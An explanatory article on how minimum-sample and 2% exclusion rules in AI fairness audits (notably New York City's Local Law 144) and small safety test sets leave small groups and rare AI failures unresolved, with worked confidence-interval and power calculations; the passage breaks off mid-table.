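# How minimum-sample rules leave small groups and rare AI failures untested, and what can be done about it

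## What a minimum-sample rule leaves out, and the statistics needed to judge one

Evaluating an AI system means running it on a sample of cases and counting what goes wrong. An auditor of a hiring tool counts how many applicants the tool selects from each ethnic group. A safety tester sends a chatbot a few hundred prompts and counts the harmful answers. Such counts mean little when the cases are few, either because a group is small or because a failure is rare. A firm's applicants may include only four Native American women. Prompts are plentiful, but a chatbot might give a dangerous answer to only one in 100,000 of them.

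A *stratum* (plural *strata*) is a part of the population of people or uses that could have its own result, such as an ethnic group, a language, a type of request or a category of harm. Strata with little data tend to appear as blanks in the published results, and readers easily mistake a blank for a good result.

### Three sources of the same blank

An *exclusion rule* lets an evaluator leave out a group or category that has too few cases. The US government's health statisticians have an unusually explicit one. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) requires staff to suppress any percentage that is based on fewer than 30 people or has too wide a range of uncertainty. AI auditors use similar cut-offs. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether small changes in a computer's arithmetic alter the results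 of fairness audits, compares selection rates only for groups with at least 100 records. To compare error rates, it also requires at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases in each group. New York City's rules for hiring tools set the cut-off at 2% of the data.

The *excluded share* is the fraction of people or uses in strata with no reported result. It can be large even when every excluded group is small. For example, ten groups that each make up 1.5% of applicants all fall below a 2% minimum, but together they make up 15% of applicants.

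Unlike a minimum-sample rule, a significance threshold keeps the small group in the evaluation but reports a gap only if chance alone would seldom produce one so large. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a proposal for training fairer models, builds this kind of threshold into a formula. Its "significant excess" is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval around a group's gap, or zero if the interval contains zero. A group with an interval of −1 to +1 percentage points therefore scores zero, and so does a group with an interval of −5 to +40. This makes sense for training, because a model trained to close every gap in a tiny group learns noise. But it can mislead as an audit score. The paper averages the score over all groups, so adding groups too small to test lowers the average.

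Even without a minimum-sample rule, a rare failure can go unrecorded because the test set is too small for it to turn up. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this risk for AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts for provoking harmful answers. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get through all 520 without a failure 59% of the time. Repeating each prompt only a few times can also miss rare failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), researchers gave each prompt to several models three times, and for several of the models a large majority of prompts produced no failures. The paper does not conclude that the models are reliable on those prompts, because three answers are too few to show it.

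### Why evaluators set minimums

One reason to set a minimum is that results for small groups are noisy. In a group of ten, one person moves the rate by ten percentage points, so a school or a vendor could fail one year and pass the next with no change in how it treats anyone. Minimums have long been debated in US school accountability, because federal law requires states to report results for groups such as English learners and students with disabilities. According to CADRE, an education research centre at the University of Colorado, privacy and reliability favour a higher minimum, while transparency and equity favour a lower one, which gives more groups a result. State minimums range from 5 to 30 students, according to the Center for Assessment's *Guidance for Addressing N-Size in School Accountability and Reporting Systems*, which concludes that no single number is right.

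Privacy is the second reason. If a school has two pupils from some group and publishes that both failed, people who know the pupils can tell who failed. The Arkansas Department of Health's *Small Numbers Standards* (2025) require staff to suppress non-zero counts below ten and any rate derived from them. Privacy is a reason not to publish a figure, but an auditor can still calculate the figure and act on it. The concern hardly applies to safety prompts that a tester made up.

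A minimum-sample rule also leaves out the work of finding enough cases from a small group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) shows that to guarantee a result for a group with 1% of the traffic, an auditor who takes cases as they arrive needs about 100 times the group's own sample, or some 30,000 cases to collect 300 from the group. A single audit of all users needs fewer cases but can miss the group completely. Suppose the tolerable failure rate is 5%, and a system fails 2% of the time for most users but 50% of the time for that 1%. The overall rate is about 2.5%, so the system passes. The hundredfold increase depends on random sampling. An evaluator who can recruit members of the group, or write prompts for the rare use, needs only the group's own sample.

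So the reasons are real, but they justify withholding a shaky number. They do not justify treating the group as if it had passed.

### Four possible results

Suppose an evaluator decides, before testing, that a failure rate above 1% is unacceptable. A stratum *passes* if the evidence rules out a rate above 1%, and *fails* if the evidence shows a rate above 1%. It is *unresolved* if the evaluator tested too few cases to tell. It is *not tested* if it had no cases or the evaluator left it out.

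Some recent proposals build these distinctions into the evaluation record. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, gives every claim about a system one of four statuses (supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable) and adds that "unresolved is not synonymous with safe". A claim about a rate counts as supported only if the highest rate compatible with the data is at or below a limit the evaluator set beforehand. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) separates "cannot determine" from "not yet tested". This is useful because an unresolved stratum needs more cases, while an untested one may be missing because nobody has noticed that it exists.

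A report that allows only "problem found" and "no problem found" counts unresolved and untested strata as passes. For example, the US Institute of Education Sciences found signs that some schools with underperforming disabled students are not identified for extra support because too few of those students sit the state exams. Such a school is left off the list, just like one whose disabled students do well. Software that declines to judge doubtful cases can create a similar gap. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) notes that the refusals may be concentrated in rare, low-traffic cases and recommends reporting them separately for each stratum.

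It is harder to establish how often AI developers merge results in this way. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, reviewed nine public disclosures about leading models and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and tests. Without both numbers, a reader cannot tell a pass from an unresolved result. The review is indirect evidence, and Kaur calls it preliminary. A missing count also does not prove that the test behind it was weak. Health statisticians, by contrast, mark the estimates they leave out. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Statistical reliability of estimates* explains that an asterisk replaces an unreliable estimate, and Parker and colleagues ask for a footnote with the reason.

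### Sample rates, true rates and exact intervals

If a hiring tool selects 2 of the 10 applicants from a group, the *sample rate* is 20%. The *true rate*, which nobody can observe directly, is the share it would select from an unlimited number of such applicants. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well.

For simple counts the standard cautious choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval. Its upper end is the true rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have a probability of just 2.5%. Its lower end is the true rate at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would have a probability of 2.5%. For *k* selections among *n* people:

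P(*k* or fewer, if the true rate is the upper end) = 0.025

P(*k* or more, if the true rate is the lower end) = 0.025

For 2 out of 10, the interval runs from 2.5% to 55.6%. Over many samples, intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so they are somewhat wider than necessary. The simpler textbook formula (the sample rate plus or minus about two standard errors) is worse because it gives an interval of zero width when the count is zero. That implies certainty in a case where a tester of rare failures needs a realistic range.

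The health statistics rule uses the width of the exact interval as well as the number of people. Applied to four samples, it gives these results:

| Sample | Sample rate | Exact 95% interval | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 2.5% to 55.6% | Suppress: fewer than 30 people |
| 6 of 30 | 20% | 7.7% to 38.6% | Suppress: interval at least 30 points wide |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 12.7% to 29.2% | Publish |
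| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% | Send to a reviewer |

A sample of thirty people therefore doesn't guarantee a usable estimate. The count of zero events goes to a human reviewer because, as Parker and colleagues note, such a count can be important information about a rare condition.

The same arithmetic works for safety tests. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early chatbot, reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. A user receives a single answer, but Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, and readers cannot tell from the published count how many of the 1,640 answers were bad.

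### Significance level, power and minimum detectable effect

Suppose a tool is known to select half of all applicants, and an auditor wants to know whether it selects a smaller share of one small group.

The *significance level* is the highest probability of a false alarm that the auditor will accept when the tool treats the group like everyone else. Auditors usually set it at 5%. If the group has 20 people and the tool treats them like everyone else, it would select 5 or fewer of them 2.1% of the time, and 6 or fewer 5.8% of the time. To stay within 5%, the auditor can raise the alarm only if the tool selects 5 or fewer.

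If a tool rejects half of all applicants, an auditor can never find a significant difference for a group of three. Even with equal treatment, the tool would reject all three one time in eight, which is too often to be significant at the 5% level. The group needs at least five members before rejecting all of them would be significant, or 14 if the tool rejects 80% of all applicants. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) maps the boundary below which the test can only return "no significant difference", for different group sizes and overall rejection rates.

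*Power* is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Suppose the tool's true selection rate is 20% for the group and 50% overall. With 20 people from the group, the auditor would find the gap 80% of the time. With 10 people, the auditor raises the alarm only if the tool selects one person or no one, which would happen 38% of the time, so the auditor would usually report "no significant difference" despite the group's severe disadvantage.

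The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that a test of a given size would usually find, which by convention means 80% of the time. It is 30 percentage points for the group of 20 and about 9 for a group of 200. An evaluator can calculate it before seeing any results, and a report that claims to have found no difference should state it.

Low statistical power is a problem for safety comparisons too. Suppose a developer says a new model halves the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur calculates that a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect that improvement only 23% of the time, and that detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

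### No failures in *n* tests

A clean test has a simple rule of its own. Let *p* be the true failure rate. One test comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The *upper bound* is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence. For 95% confidence it is the rate at which a completely clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

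(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the rate could still be 1%. Srivastava lists the exact numbers: 29 clean tests for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The approximation is still close at 20 tests, where it gives 15% against an exact 14%. It breaks down at three tests, where it gives 100% against an exact 63%. Three clean answers to a prompt are therefore compatible with a model that fails on that prompt more than half the time.

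The usual source for the rule is a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* It considers a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The upper bound on the risk of a serious reaction is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%, so 167 patients were too few to show that the new agent was as safe as the old one. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a damaged blood vessel. The upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations.

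Software may report a higher upper limit than 3/*n* for the same data. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but with no failures the lower limit is zero, so the upper limit has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. That upper limit is about 3.7/*n*, which is why the table above shows 3.6% for 0 of 100, while the rule of three gives 3%.

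The derivation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and are independent of one another. Three hundred rewordings of ten prompts provide less evidence than 300 independent tests.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that people adopt the rule-of-three bound to be cautious and then misuse it as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the supposedly cautious bound as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, lower than the 5.3% from an estimate that also drew on what doctors knew about the test.

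They propose combining the data with prior knowledge. For the contrast agent, an analyst who starts from the old agent's risk gets a 95% limit of 0.11% instead of 1.8%. Both calculations use the same 167 patients, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the starting assumption. The old agent's long record makes that assumption reasonable, but an evaluator who has no comparable record for an AI system should report the limit calculated from the data alone.

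## Deciding which groups an audit counts

Before calculating anything, an auditor has to decide which groups get a result. The best-documented rule for AI systems is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023. It bars employers from using software to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor may leave any group that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the results.

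### What the audit calculates

Under *The Rules of the City of New York*, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each group. The *selection rate* is the share of the group's applicants that the tool moves forward. The *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest rate among the groups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the *scoring rate*, the share of the group with a score above the median for all applicants.

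The auditor compares men with women, then seven racial and ethnic categories, then the 14 combinations of sex and race, so a full audit has 23 impact ratios. The employer must publish a summary on its website before using the tool, but the law sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law requires no specific action in response to the results. Readers tend to compare the ratios with 0.8 anyway, because federal agencies have long used that number as a warning sign.

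If an auditor leaves out the impact ratio of a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, the summary must still give the auditor's reason, the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate. A reader can recover the missing ratio by dividing that rate by the published rate of the most selected category, so the exclusion rule is mild as written. The rule can't be a privacy measure, because it requires employers to publish the count and the rate even for a group of three people. The only remaining justification is that ratios for small groups are noisy.

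The department's guidance is looser than the rule. Under the guidance, auditors can leave a category under 2% out of "the required calculations", which include the selection rate. Its answer on exclusions does not mention what the employer must still publish, so an auditor who relied on that answer alone could leave out more than the rule allows.

### Seventeen applicants

The city's rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants. These are five of its 14 combinations of sex and race, with each one's share of the data added:

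| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 | 16.0% |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 | 8.8% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 15 | 46.9% | 0.898 | 1.2% |
| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 0.878 | 0.9% |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 | 0.7% |

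Of the 14 combinations, only Native American women have an impact ratio below 0.8. They make up 0.7% of the data, so the auditor could leave them out. The auditor could also leave out Native American men, and Native Americans as a whole, who are 41 people or 1.6% of the data. The audit would then contain no impact ratio for Native Americans, and its lowest ratio would be 0.806.

However, a ratio of 0.789 for 17 people is very weak evidence of a problem. The ratio would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of these women, and 0.68 if it had selected one fewer. The exact 95% interval for 7 out of 17 runs from 18% to 67%. Dividing by the white men's rate gives a ratio between 0.35 and 1.29, a range too wide to show whether the tool disadvantages this group. Even a tool that selected these women at the same rate as white men would pick seven or fewer of the 17 about 25% of the time.

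The evidence of a gap is much stronger for Black men, even though their ratio is above 0.8. Taken on its own, a difference as large as the one between 95 of 226 and 215 of 412 would arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time if there were no real gap. A reader who uses 0.8 as a pass mark would therefore clear Black men and worry about the group for which the evidence is weak.

The example also contains an arithmetic error, which matters to anyone who uses it to check audit software. Its table of racial categories lists 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected, for a ratio of 0.97. But the Hispanic men and women in the combined table total only 395 applicants and 172 selections, which would give a ratio of 0.84.

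### A percentage is the wrong measure of noise

The precision of a selection rate depends on how many people are in the group, and hardly at all on their share of the dataset. In the city's second example, an audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", there are 168 applicants. Two percent of 168 is 3.4, so even a group of four must get an impact ratio.

One such group is Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four scored above the median, a rate of 75%, with an exact confidence interval from 19% to 99%. They tie with Hispanic men for the highest rate in the audit, so the auditor compares every other group's rate with theirs. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75 without any change in their own scores.

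At the other extreme, an auditor with data on 100,000 people could leave out a group of 1,999. This is how the 2% line works at three sizes:

| People in the audit | Largest group the auditor may leave out | Smallest group that must get a ratio | 95% interval for that smallest group, if the tool selects half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 | 3 | 4 | 7% to 93% |
| 2,571 | 51 | 52 | 36% to 64% |
| 100,000 | 1,999 | 2,000 | 48% to 52% |

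So the rule demands a ratio when the data are nearly worthless and allows a blank when they are excellent.

A minimum based on share also requires more people as the data grow. A group that makes up 1% of applicants stays under 2% however long the auditor collects data, so more data never guarantees that the group will get a ratio. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2024) lists 2020 census figures for New York, where Native American women are 0.11% of the population and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women are 0.02%. An auditor who drew applicants at random from the city's population would need about 27,000 of them to expect 30 Native American women, and the 2% minimum would then be 540 people.

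Eight of the 16 groups in that census table are below 2%, and together they hold about 5% of the population. The law allows an auditor to exclude these communities but does not require it, so Galdon Clavell and González Sendino go too far when they write that it "systematically excludes" them. One community they name, people of two or more races, makes up 3.4% of the population when men and women are combined, so it would exceed 2% in the racial comparison and fall below it only when the auditor splits it by sex. Applicant pools also differ from the census. In the city's first example, Native Americans are 1.6% of applicants, about seven times their share of the population.

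The alternative is to set the minimum as a number of people. US health statisticians use a minimum of 30. That rule would suppress every combination of sex and race in the culture-fit example, where the largest has 20 members, but it would keep the group of 1,999.

US states also use a count for school accountability. Their experience shows that counts have a weakness, because the result depends on how the evaluator divides the data. Suppose a state sets a minimum of 20 and a district has ten schools with 15 English learners each. None of those 150 pupils would count as English learners in any school's rating, though the district has plenty of data on them. A state can reduce the loss by combining several years of data or by also reporting results for the district. The same thing can happen with a hiring tool. If ten employers audit it separately, with 17 Native American women in each audit,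 all ten get an unusable number, while a single audit of the pooled data would include 170 women.

### When auditors may use invented applicants

The city's rules also set a threshold for the audit as a whole. An auditor must normally use historical data, the records of how the tool treated real applicants. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* allows other "test data" if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit". The audit summary must then explain why the auditor did not use historical data and how they obtained the test data.

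The department has not defined a statistically significant audit and leaves the judgement to the auditor. The phrase is confusing because significance is a property of a difference between groups. A very large audit of a perfectly even-handed tool would find no significant difference, but it would be excellent evidence. A workable definition would state the smallest gap that the audit must be able to detect. The notice instead gives examples based on length of time, in which six months of one employment agency's data are too little and three years of an employer's data are enough, with no mention of how many people applied.

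Good test data could help small groups. An auditor could write 500 realistic applications, attach each one to applicants of different backgrounds and see whether the tool treats them differently. But in one of the notice's examples, an employer with three years of sufficient data may not rely on an audit that uses test data, and the notice makes no exception for a group with 17 members. The requirements are minimums, so the auditor could still add such a test to the required audit.

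Some audits have used worthless test data. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined every Local Law 144 audit they could find. Of the audit reports, 16% used test data, 75% used historical data, and the researchers could not identify the source for the rest. At least one auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random-number generator, so the numbers in the table looked like results but carried no information about how the tool treats anyone. Another report's test data gave every group an identical selection rate.

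### The federal guidelines behind the rule

The 0.8 benchmark comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the "four-fifths rule", the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning a disproportionate effect on the group with the lower rate. The rule is a rough guide for enforcement. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, as it might be for the Black men in the city's example. A larger gap may not count if the differences are "based on small numbers and are not statistically significant", which fits the 17 Native American women.

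Under the guidelines, if the numbers suggest adverse impact but are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at how the same procedure worked in similar circumstances elsewhere. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), an employer with too few selections to judge adverse impact also has a duty to keep collecting data on each part of the process until there is enough to show that the process as a whole has no adverse impact, or until the job changes substantially.

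The same part of the guidelines contains a 2% threshold, which is probably the source of the city's. Under the guidelines, employers should assess adverse impact at least once a year for each group that makes up 2% or more of the local labour force or of the relevant workforce. The city added its 2% permission after a round of public comments and listed the change in its notice without explaining the number.

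The federal threshold depends on the people who could have applied, while the city's depends on those who appear in the data. If a group makes up 5% of the local labour force but only 1% of a company's applicants, perhaps because the company's recruiting puts them off, the federal threshold keeps that group in the assessment, but the city's lets the auditor drop it. The city's rules on exclusions also don't require auditors to keep collecting data on a dropped group until they can judge it.

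### The federal rules in December 2026

The US government is now dismantling the guidelines. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage employers to take race into account. The federal personnel office, OPM, cited that opinion when it removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the change took effect on July 31 and has limited practical impact on private employers.

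The EEOC has planned a final rule to rescind its version of the guidelines and a separate proposal to end the related record-keeping duty, according to the law firm Constangy's *The Big Ten*. Later in the year, the EEOC sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule appears to have come out by early December 2026. The record-keeping duty remains in force. On June 24, two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, the White House office that approves federal paperwork renewed it until June 30, 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). The renewal does not stop the EEOC from ending the duty sooner.

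A second proposal affects the city more directly. Since 1966 larger employers have had to file an annual form, the EEO-1, that counts their workers by sex, race and type of job. The EEOC voted 2–1 in July to abolish the requirement, subject to public comment and a final vote, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026), an opinion piece against the change, reported that the comment period ended on August 24. This proposal also does not seem to be final yet.

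The impact ratio and the 2% permission are in the city's own rules, so they would survive both repeals. The definition of "category" is less secure, because it means any category that employers must report on the EEO-1. If the federal government abolishes the form, the city's rule will point to a reporting duty that no longer exists. The city could fix this by copying the current list of categories into its rules. If it doesn't, auditors and employers could argue about which groups the law still covers.

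The federal form affects which groups an audit can count. The EEOC withdrew the option of reporting non-binary employees in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026). As a result, non-binary applicants have no category of their own under the city's definition, however large their share of the data.

Ending the record-keeping duty might do more damage in the long run. The EEO-1 covers current employees, but a bias audit needs the race and sex of applicants. The federal duty is one of the main reasons employers ask applicants for this information. The city forbids auditors to infer race or sex with software, so if employers stop asking, the auditor has no substitute for the missing data.

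### What published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of those low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women.

Wright and colleagues had earlier found only 13 audit reports. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of their results, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This is compatible with the much less favourable 53% because the 96% is a share of ratios and the 53% is a share of audits. If each of an audit's 23 ratios independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 61% of audits would have at least one ratio below 0.8.

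Wright and colleagues also found that 20% of their 386 ratios had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups. If the missing item was usually the ratio itself, the 96% covers only the reported ratios, and about 77% of all 386 would have a reported ratio above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues saw the same pattern in their larger collection. Because auditors may exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data, they frequently reported no impact ratio for Native Americans or for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders.

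Permission to exclude a small group causes a further problem if that group is the most selected. The city's impact ratio compares each group with the most selected one, so no ratio should be above 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that was. Most of these came from one auditing firm's way of combining data. In another case, the auditor appears to have chosen the comparison group only from groups with more than 2% of the data, then reported a ratio for a smaller group with a higher rate. That choice is defensible because it avoids comparing everyone with a group of four people. But it changes other groups' ratios, and the city's rules don't address it.

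These audits are not a random sample of hiring tools. Employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their software, and the researchers found audits from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers also seem to have posted the same results, so there are fewer than 116 independent results.

The city has not checked the audits closely, either. The New York State Comptroller, who audits city agencies, published a review of the law's enforcement in December 2025. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*) and judged enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). For 32 companies, the city had identified one possible violation, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*,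 2026). The exclusion rule is mild only if employers publish the count and rate of each group they leave out, which for now depends largely on their good faith.

### Applicants with no recorded race or sex

Missing data on race or sex leaves more people out of audits than the 2% rule does. In the city's first example, the three combinations of race and sex under 2% contain 73 people, but the tool also assessed 250 people whose race or sex the employer did not know. The auditor must report their number but leaves them out of every calculation. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, those applicants far outnumbered the rest.

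To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that each group could have. If a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of them selected, and the audit has *x* people of unknown background, then

*s* / (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

The lowest possible selection rate for the group assumes that all the applicants whose group is unknown belong to it and that the tool rejected them all. The highest assumes that they all belong to it and that the tool selected them all. Dividing these two rates by the rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio. For the 17 Native American women and 250 applicants whose group is unknown, the range is 0.05 to 1.84.

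On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. This is an extreme case, because the unknown applicants cannot all belong to every group. In the city's example, the same method would allow even white men's selection rate to be as low as 32%, instead of 52%. The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, and found that 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8. In the city's example, about two of the 250 unknown applicants would then be Native American women, and their ratio would be between 0.71 and 0.91.

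The milder assumption may be too mild. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on how employers collect such data and concluded that people who don't answer are unlikely to resemble those who do. So the figures show how much the missing data could hide, not how many tools are biased. Employers could narrow the ranges with little effort, because they know how many of the unknown applicants their tool selected. The researchers recommend that auditors publish that number.

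### Keeping, scrapping or replacing the 2% line

According to Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, auditors who leave out small groups usually say the groups have too few people for meaningful statistics. That is true for a group of 17, and publishing a ratio of 0.789 could prompt headlines about discrimination based on a single selection. The rule also lets auditors decide whether to leave out a small group and requires the underlying numbers to be public.

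But this argument only supports leaving out groups with few people, while the city's rule leaves out groups that make up a small share of applicants. A small share means few people only in small and medium-sized audits. If a tool has assessed 100,000 applicants, there is no statistical reason to omit a group of 1,999, and large vendors are the most likely to have that much data.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells bias audits and audit software, want the city to remove the 2% rule. Without other changes, every audit would then have to report noisy ratios for groups of three or four people. Those groups would also more often have the highest selection rate by luck, which lowers every other group's ratio. An auditor can avoid this second problem by comparing each group with all other applicants combined. In the city's first example, this raises the ratio for Native American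 women from 0.789 to 0.87. But the comparison is less strict, and the ratio for Black men, for whom there is better evidence of a gap, also rises from 0.81 to 0.87.

A better rule would make auditors publish each group's number of applicants, number of selections and confidence interval, whatever its size. If the interval for the impact ratio includes both 0.8 and 1, the auditor would mark the group as unresolved and carry its data forward to the next audit, much as employers should keep collecting data under the federal guidelines. An auditor would need about 130 Native American women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap as large as the one in the example. One employer with 17 a year would take nearly eight years to reach that number, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the tool. Eight similar employers could reach it in one year by pooling their records, and the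 city already allows them to share an audit.

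## Reading a result of "no significant difference"

A group's result can still be easy to misread when the group stays in the audit. In New York City's example with 2,571 applicants, the tool selects 42% of Black men and 48% of everyone else. The 95% interval for that gap runs from 13 percentage points below everyone else to 1 point above, so the gap is not significant. The gap for Native American women is almost the same size and also not significant, but its interval is much wider, from 26 points below to 17 above.

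An auditor could truthfully report "no significant difference" for both Black men and Native American women. But the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap the test would usually find, is about 10 points for Black men and 34 for Native American women. The result therefore makes a very large gap unlikely for Black men, but the tool could still be selecting Native American women less than half as often as everyone else.

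### How extreme a gap has to be

When a group is very small, the test may be unable to flag it unless the tool rejects nearly everyone in it. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* calls this a resolution limit. If a tool rejects 30% of all applicants, the paper's test can flag a group of ten only when the tool rejects at least 6 of them. The minimum rises to 8 at an overall rejection rate of 40%, and to 9 at 50%.

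The limit is strictest for selective tools. If a tool rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members to show a significant difference, even if the tool rejects every one of them. The exact number depends on the test, but a one-sided exact test at the 5% level would still need 29.

Even for a group above the limit, the test may have little chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose a tool rejects 90% of applicants overall and 97% of a group of 35, so the group's members are less than a third as likely to be selected as applicants overall. The test flags the group only if the tool rejects all 35, which would happen 34% of the time. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls the sizes below the limit a "no-power zone", but power stays low well above the limit.

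If a tool rejects half of all applicants, it must reject nine members of a group of ten before the counts alone can prove a gap. The 2025 paper goes too far when it concludes that the group needs nine rejections for "a legitimate discrimination complaint". One rejected applicant could have a legitimate complaint if the employer's emails showed that it had set up the tool to avoid people like them.

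### One test for large groups, another for small ones

Both of the paper's tests estimate the difference between a group's selection rate and the rate for everyone else. For large groups the auditor can use a standard formula, known as a Wald interval. If the tool selects a share *p* of the group's *n* members and a share *q* of the *m* other people, the 95% interval is

(*p* − *q*) ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*m*]

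The auditor flags the group if the interval excludes zero. The interval for Black men above comes from this formula, which is unreliable when any count is small. The paper therefore uses it only if the tool has selected at least 30 people and rejected at least 30, both inside and outside the group. If a tool selects 10% of applicants, a group would need about 300 members to meet that condition.

Smaller groups get a Bayesian test, which starts from an assumption about the rates and updates it with the data:

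1. Count the people selected and rejected inside the group, and the people selected and rejected outside it.
2. Add one to each of the four counts. This represents a starting assumption that all selection rates are equally plausible.
3. Have a computer draw thousands of pairs of selection rates that fit these counts, and calculate the difference for each pair.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the differences. Flag the group if the remaining range excludes zero.

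Of the 17 Native American women, 7 were selected and 10 were rejected. Adding one to each count gives 8 and 11, which puts the plausible selection rate between 21% and 64%. The rate for everyone else was 48%, so the plausible difference runs from −26 to +17 percentage points.

The researchers compared their method with a common rule that flags any gap above 10 points. They split a dataset of US criminal defendants into training and test data 20 different ways. For one small group, the fixed rule found a violation in about half of the splits, while the new method gave the same answer every time. That consistency is an improvement for an auditor worried about false alarms, but a test with almost no power is also very consistent, because it nearly always finds no violation.

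### A medical audit in which no group was large enough

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, built a fairness audit for models that predict medical risk and then looked for when the audit fails. They used simulated patients, so they knew where the real gaps were. The benchmark covers 16 diseases and compares patients by 15 characteristics, such as race, income and age. For each characteristic, it measures two gaps between groups, one in the share of sick patients the model catches and one in the share of healthy patients the model wrongly flags, and reports the larger.

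Their power table is for a true gap of 5 percentage points:

| Patients per group | Chance of detecting a 5-point gap | Stated minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9% | 6.5 points |
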